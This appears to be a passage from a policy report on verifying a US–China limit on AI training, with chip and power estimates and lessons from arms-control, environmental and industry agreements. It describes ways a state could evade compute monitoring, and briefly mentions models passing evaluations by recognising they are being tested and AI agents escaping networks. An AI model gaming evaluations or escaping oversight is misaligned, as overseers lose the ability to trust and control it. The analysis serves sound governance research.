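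Experiments in 2026 tested parts of the sensor layer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the experimenter hid training inside apparently ordinary use. This is a realistic way to cheat, but disguising the work of one instrumented chip is much simpler than disguising that of a whole data centre, where an owner could add meaningless computation to mask the pattern. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world, so that inspectors do not need a device on every chip.

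None of this has been tried between two rival states. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers. Amodo, one of the companies involved, supplied the equipment for the H200 measurements. It argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that compliance with AI rules can be checked, but it has a commercial interest in governments believing this.

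### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. In practice, a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 such chips (10^26 ÷ 3.1 × 10^21). At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 320 chips, which draw about 450 kilowatts.

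Newer chips do the same work with less power. According to Nvidia's specifications, each of the 72 Blackwell chips in a GB200 rack performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. Each chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run, over 90 days | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 13,000 chips, 26 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | 320 chips, 0.45 megawatts | 130 chips, 0.26 megawatts |

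*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The number has surely grown since then, but inspectors looking for a run of 10^26 operations would still have a manageable list of places to visit. For a run of 10^24, the 130 Blackwell chips fit into two racks, in a building that need not use more electricity than a hospital.

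Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. If so, states could probably use existing methods to enforce a cap of 10^26 operations, but would struggle to enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take almost eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished, but a run of 10^24 would take about a month.

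### Better algorithms make small runs dangerous

Compute becomes a worse guide to danger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year as researchers improve their methods. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the power needed falls almost fivefold annually. A capability that takes 45 megawatts to reach would take about 0.4 megawatts three years later.

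States could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they couldn't do so for long. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If that limit also had to fall to a third each year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider this unacceptable, so they want to restrict the research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for officials to interview and keep track of.

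The research ban is the weakest part of the draft. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, which needs power lines, because someone can develop a better algorithm on paper and test it on a small number of chips. The ban would also require governments to monitor scientists and decide what they may publish, and those powers could help a would-be dictator. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of tyranny, since a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

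Shavit's more modest defence is that the most advanced models will probably go on needing the largest training runs. If so, a cap would delay each new level of capability and give society time to prepare, even though the same capability would later become cheap. That is a good reason for a cap, but not for a halt lasting decades. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written for Mint by some of those who proposed the hardwired pause, also accepts that the pause's length would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

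### Dangers that a training cap misses

A model can become more dangerous after its main training. Developers can give it further training that uses comparatively little compute, connect it to new tools or let it work on a problem for longer. Someone could also steal the weights and run them on hardware that no inspector knows about. Shavit says his system would not prevent the spread of a dangerous model once someone had trained it.

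The MIRI draft's lower limit for further training covers part of this problem. The draft acknowledges that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 it treated this as a minor concern, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. But by July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" out of concern about automated AI development. If models can do much of the research themselves, a company could make rapid progress using chips that it truthfully declares are only running an existing model.

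The tools that Baker and colleagues describe could help, because they are meant to establish which models, data and code ran on a group of chips. States could then agree that a new model must pass certain tests before its developer uses it widely, even internally. Inspectors would need to verify that the model in use was the one the developer had tested. They would also need tests that a model could not pass by recognising that it was being tested, and chip records cannot provide such tests.

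A training cap also would not stop a government from using an existing model to entrench itself. In the hardwired pause, some inference-only chips would run only approved models, so whoever approved the models would hold considerable power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification itself can centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses it to shut down chips.

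### Could a state hide a data centre?

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is three times the number required for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. A state that gathered those chips in one place would have to hide about 45 megawatts of power demand for each such run, but it could generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that. They also caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other bunkers.

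A cheater would have to avoid every kind of detection at once. A technician could reveal a hidden reactor, and even if the staff stayed loyal, a distributor's records could show 30,000 chips that no declared site contains. According to the hardwired pause proposal, going significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, a project far larger than the example above. A secret attempt to overtake today's frontier is therefore unlikely to succeed at present, but there is less reason to be confident that a secret attempt to match it would fail.

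No system will prove that a country has no hidden chips, so states would have to accept some uncertainty. How much they could accept depends on what a successful cheat could gain. A 90% chance of detection would be ample if a hidden project could produce only a slightly better chatbot. But if the project could produce a decisive military advantage, the remaining 10% chance of missing it might be enough to make a rival resume its own programme.

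### Could inspectors steal secrets?

A Chinese inspector in an American training centre would be close to some of the most valuable commercial and military secrets in the country. The MIRI draft increases the risk that such secrets leak by giving inspectors supervised access to all the code and data of medium-sized training runs, although they would not be allowed to take any storage devices away.

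Other designs expose less. In Shavit's design, inspectors mostly see hashes, which reveal nothing about a model by themselves, and owners can send chips to a neutral site instead of letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive records on a small cluster of computers that both sides have inspected and physically secured. The cluster would report only whether the run complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that verification aims to show one state that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this possible, but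 most of those tools still need years of work, and the methods available now rely on in-person inspections.

Inspections would reveal where a state's chips were, even if inspectors learned nothing about the models. Scher and colleagues want states to concentrate chips in fewer places, partly because the chips would then be easier to disable if a state broke the treaty. A government that feared attack would see this as a reason to refuse, much as Iraq's government did with weapons inspections. Large data centres are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. The fear is more serious for military and intelligence sites, where the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

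### Is such a treaty politically possible?

Many people who want a slowdown doubt that a treaty will bring one. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has assessed AI risks for the US government, called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, which takes a two-thirds majority. He and his brother Edouard expect Trump and Xi to strike a deal directly after an AI system has killed many people. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers neither to count on the two leaders nor to rule them out.

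Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist, but they think it would if leaders understood the danger. This may be too optimistic, since Trump has heard the warnings and dismissed them. Public opinion gives their view some support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. However, people who believe this would not necessarily support allowing Chinese inspectors into Texas.

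States could work up to the full treaty in stages. Scher and colleagues propose six, starting with joint declarations and limited disclosure. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about very large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems. These steps would not restrict either country but would give officials practice in checking each other's claims. A US president can also make some agreements without Senate approval, although a successor can abandon them more easily than a treaty.

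The Harrises' scenario makes preparation more urgent. Jeremie Harris said that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. If a disaster forced the two governments into a deal next year, tamper-resistant chip records would probably not be ready. The governments could still count chips at the large sites they knew about and switch off any whose use they could not verify. It is much easier to confirm that a chip has no power than to confirm what it is computing, but the chips they switched off would also stop serving hospitals, companies and the public. To avoid such shutdowns, governments would have to pay for better verification tools before they needed them.

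## What does the record of earlier agreements show?

Governments and industries have often agreed to limit dangerous activities. The results range from the near-elimination of ozone-destroying chemicals to a weapons ban that one signatory broke on a vast scale. Comparing these cases helps show when inspections like those proposed for AI chips and data centres matter, and what else has led parties to comply.

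### A weapons ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

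At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. But they had no proof until October 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain.

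Proof did not end the Soviet programme either. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it. President Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed that year to let foreign experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996. *Nuclear blindness*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, lists questions that were still unanswered years later, including what had happened to the seed cultures for the weapons.

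The ban on biological weapons was hard to check because much of the equipment in a vaccine plant can also make weapons. AI chips likewise have both harmless and dangerous uses. But the largest AI projects are easier to find than a laboratory because they need so much electricity. The Soviet case also supports keeping some details secret. Leitenberg reports that the US Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied them.

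Governments are still arguing about verification. Members of the convention began negotiating a binding protocol on it in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The deadlock lasted until 2022, when members put the subject back on their agenda, Italy's ambassador recalled in a speech reported by CBW Events. CBW Events also reported that by February 2026 members had reached a consensus that their 2027 conference should create a working group on compliance and verification.

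### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the inspectorate that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and declare factories that handle listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction and inspects the factories. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of weapons, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of them.

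Inspectors can check what a state declares much more easily than they can find what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone attacked a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

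Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection almost anywhere in another's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria's punishment was slow and light. Members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, four years after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and a government that has gassed its own citizens probably cares little about losing its vote.

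Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI treaty would face a gap between declared and hidden activity. The convention's general ban always covered Novichok agents, but its list of chemicals that states must declare did not include them until members added them in 2019. An AI treaty's lists would go out of date faster, because AI developers change their methods far more often than chemists invent nerve agents.

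### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material from civilian use. Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspected its declared uranium about twice a year and reported no breach. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly.

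The inspectors had followed the rules of the time, which required them to check that declared material was still in place but not to search for other facilities. The interval between visits was another weakness. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash project to build a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, planning to extract the uranium between two inspections. The war stopped the project. A 90-day AI training run could also begin and end between half-yearly visits to a data centre, so proposals for AI inspections rely on chips that keep a record of their work.

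The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors enter undeclared buildings and take environmental samples. In 1992, such samples had already indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its neighbours had more than a decade of warning but found no penalty that deterred it.

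### Two tools against misjudgement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important messages took around 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. This "hotline" used teletype instead of telephones because written text leaves less room for mistranslation. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

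The hotline's value became clear in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. When American aircraft took off towards the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Leaders could also use the line to send false information. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied with a misleading account of how Soviet troops had come to be there.

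The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed one another. It barred commanders from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to signal before manoeuvres that might cause a collision. Officers of the two navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement provided for no inspectors or penalties, but American naval officers credited it with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. It could not settle underlying disputes between the governments. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about where foreign warships could sail.

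These arrangements are the closest precedents for the US–China channel on AI incidents. However, while a captain can see which country's ship has cut across his bow, engineers may need days to find out whose AI agents have entered their network. Countries also vary in their willingness to keep talking during political disputes. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China suspended maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan.

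### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail* credits it with phasing out 98% of these chemicals worldwide and treats it as an exception among environmental treaties.

The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% and later 50% below that level by fixed dates. In 1990, members agreed to a full phase-out. They also had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that refused to join, which would cost those countries suppliers and customers. Poorer members got extra time and, from 1991, money from a fund to help pay for the change. Chemical companies had begun to develop substitutes, and large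 producers such as DuPont could profit from selling them.

Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

AI fits this pattern only in part. A few companies make the most advanced chips, as a few once made most CFCs, so states inside an agreement could refuse to supply those outside it. But atmospheric measurements can reveal secret CFC production, and they can't reveal a secret training run. A more capable model also has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, while a company or army that accepts a weaker AI system gives up an advantage.

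### Chemical companies that set their own targets

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the American industry's trade association launched a code called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes in industries that the public thinks lack self-control or are inherently unsafe, and many people would now describe AI that way.

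The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required level of emissions. Each company set its own targets and sent the association an annual self-assessment of its progress. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have met the duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association had never expelled any member for breaking the codes.

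King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used legally required emissions reports from 3,606 American facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996. About 130 companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

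Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who compared only members before and after could have concluded that the programme was a great success.

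Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join for the good publicity, which would make the programme look worse than it is. To correct for this, they used influences on membership that should not directly affect the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join, but would not by itself clean up its Louisiana plant. They estimated that the effect of membership on a plant's pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase.

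Both studies cover a programme without outside checks. In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Responsible Care closely resembles the AI safety frameworks, in which each developer chooses its own thresholds and judges its own results. But King and Lenox could do their study only because a law made every large plant, member or not, publish its emissions. AI developers publish no comparable figures on dangerous failures, so nobody can yet run the same test on them.

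### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from rival companies spends weeks at a plant and grades it. INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other companies but not with the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

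INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its findings to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades, although better equipment and the Commission's own rules also contributed. But peer inspection has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed the damage.

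Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at one would damage them all. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of what the teams at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do. But most nuclear operators of the 1980s sold electricity in protected local markets, so they could teach neighbouring companies something useful without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no American agency can shut down a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor.

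### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the agency handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty by reporting promptly. They and other aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports.

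The aviation reporting scheme shows that people report more when the recipient cannot punish them, which suggests that AI incident reports might go to a body separate from the regulator. The reports cannot be used to measure how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. A developer that reports how its agents escaped may also reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do, whereas a pilot who reports a confusing chart gives nothing away.

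### Do treaties achieve their aims on average?

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for a pattern across many treaties. They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically.

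Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no significant benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security, and some may have done harm. Studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

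In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Agreements negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better, and Mathieu Poirier suggested in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that smaller meant fewer than about five countries. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, was published beforehand and included the comparisons by enforcement and size, so the team did not choose them after seeing the results.

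Trade treaties may work because a country can retaliate when another breaks its promises. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another. If one country breaks its promise on steel, another can raise its tariffs on cars. Disarmament agreements offer no such simple exchange, so they rely more on independent inspection. An AI agreement could copy the trade model by offering members chips or market access that they would lose if they cheated.

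The effects of treaties also appeared early. Studies that measured from the date of signing found the largest effects, those measuring from ratification found much smaller ones, and those measuring from entry into force found none, according to Steven Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the legal duty does. If so, AI declarations may be useful even without ratification, but their effect may fade.

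The finding on transparency weighs against AI agreements, which mostly require disclosure, but it is not conclusive. Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, and many of the treaties concerned matters such as human rights, where a government that reports on itself has little to fear from other states. There are also exceptions to the averages, such as the Montreal Protocol. And governments may accept strict enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their compliance would be wrongly attributed to the penalties.

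### Signatories who would have behaved anyway

That last problem, selection, affects every attempt to judge a treaty by its members' behaviour. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention more than two years later, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme after signing, so the convention does not explain what either superpower did.

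Suppose 80 states have no interest in some weapon and 20 want it. The 80 sign a treaty banning it, the other 20 stay out, and 15 of them build it. The treaty has not changed any state's decision, even though 75% of non-members have the weapon and no members do.

It is hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and *Durable institution under fire?* gives the treaty and the institutions around it part of the credit. But many members did not want a bomb, could not afford one or relied on American protection. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that the ideal test would compare the real world with one in which the treaty never existed.

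The record also overstates compliance, because a state that cheats without being caught counts as compliant. In 1988, a researcher assessing the biological weapons ban could have listed the Soviet Union only as a suspect, and it might have remained one without a defector's account. For hotlines, the record can understate their value, because nobody can count the wars that a timely message prevented.

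### What the agreements that held had in common

| Agreement | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Complaint to the Security Council | Soviet Union broke it for years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | Lost votes, outside sanctions | Declared stocks gone; some attacks since |
| Nuclear safeguards before 1991 | Inspectors at declared sites | Referral to the Security Council | Missed Iraq's programme |
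| Hotline and Incidents at Sea | Each side observes the other | Retaliation, greater risk of war | Mostly held |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports, measurements of the air | Lost trade and funding | Held, with one large known evasion |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Each company itself | Expulsion, never used | No measurable benefit |
| INPO | Rival engineers, backed by a regulator | Higher premiums, possible closure | Largely successful |
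| Aviation reporting | Not a promise that needs checking | Loss of immunity for those who stay silent | Widely used |

Successful agreements often set precise duties. A captain knows whether he has aimed a gun at another ship, and a government knows whether it has halved its use of CFCs. Chemical companies, by contrast, could decide for themselves what counted as progress. Many successful agreements also carried penalties or benefits that mattered to their members. Countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly to avoid losing trade, and pilots report partly to protect their licences, whereas Syria had little reason to fear the penalty it received.

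How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what a party could gain by cheating in secret. Neither navy wanted an accidental collision, so their agreement could work without inspectors. The Soviet military believed that secret biological weapons would give it an advantage, and a ban without inspectors did not stop it from pursuing them. An AI incident channel is more like the naval agreement, and a limit on training is more like the weapons ban. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors enforcing such a limit must also be able to visit sites the state has not declared.

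Having few parties seems to help an agreement, but it is not essential. The hotline had two, while nearly every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol may have succeeded because a small number of companies produced most of the chemicals. By that measure, conditions for an AI agreement are still favourable, because the developers and chip-makers whose cooperation matters most are in a few countries.

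The evidence is not enough to determine which of these features makes an agreement effective. INPO has expert inspectors, financial incentives, few members and a powerful regulator, and no similar scheme lacks just one of them. It is also unclear whether disclosure can restrain anyone without a penalty. Emissions in the chemical industry fell sharply while companies had to publish them, but King and Lenox did not test whether publication was the cause. There is least evidence about parties that believe a forbidden technology would give them a decisive and lasting advantage. The nearest example here is the Soviet biological programme, a single case under a treaty with no means of detecting violations.
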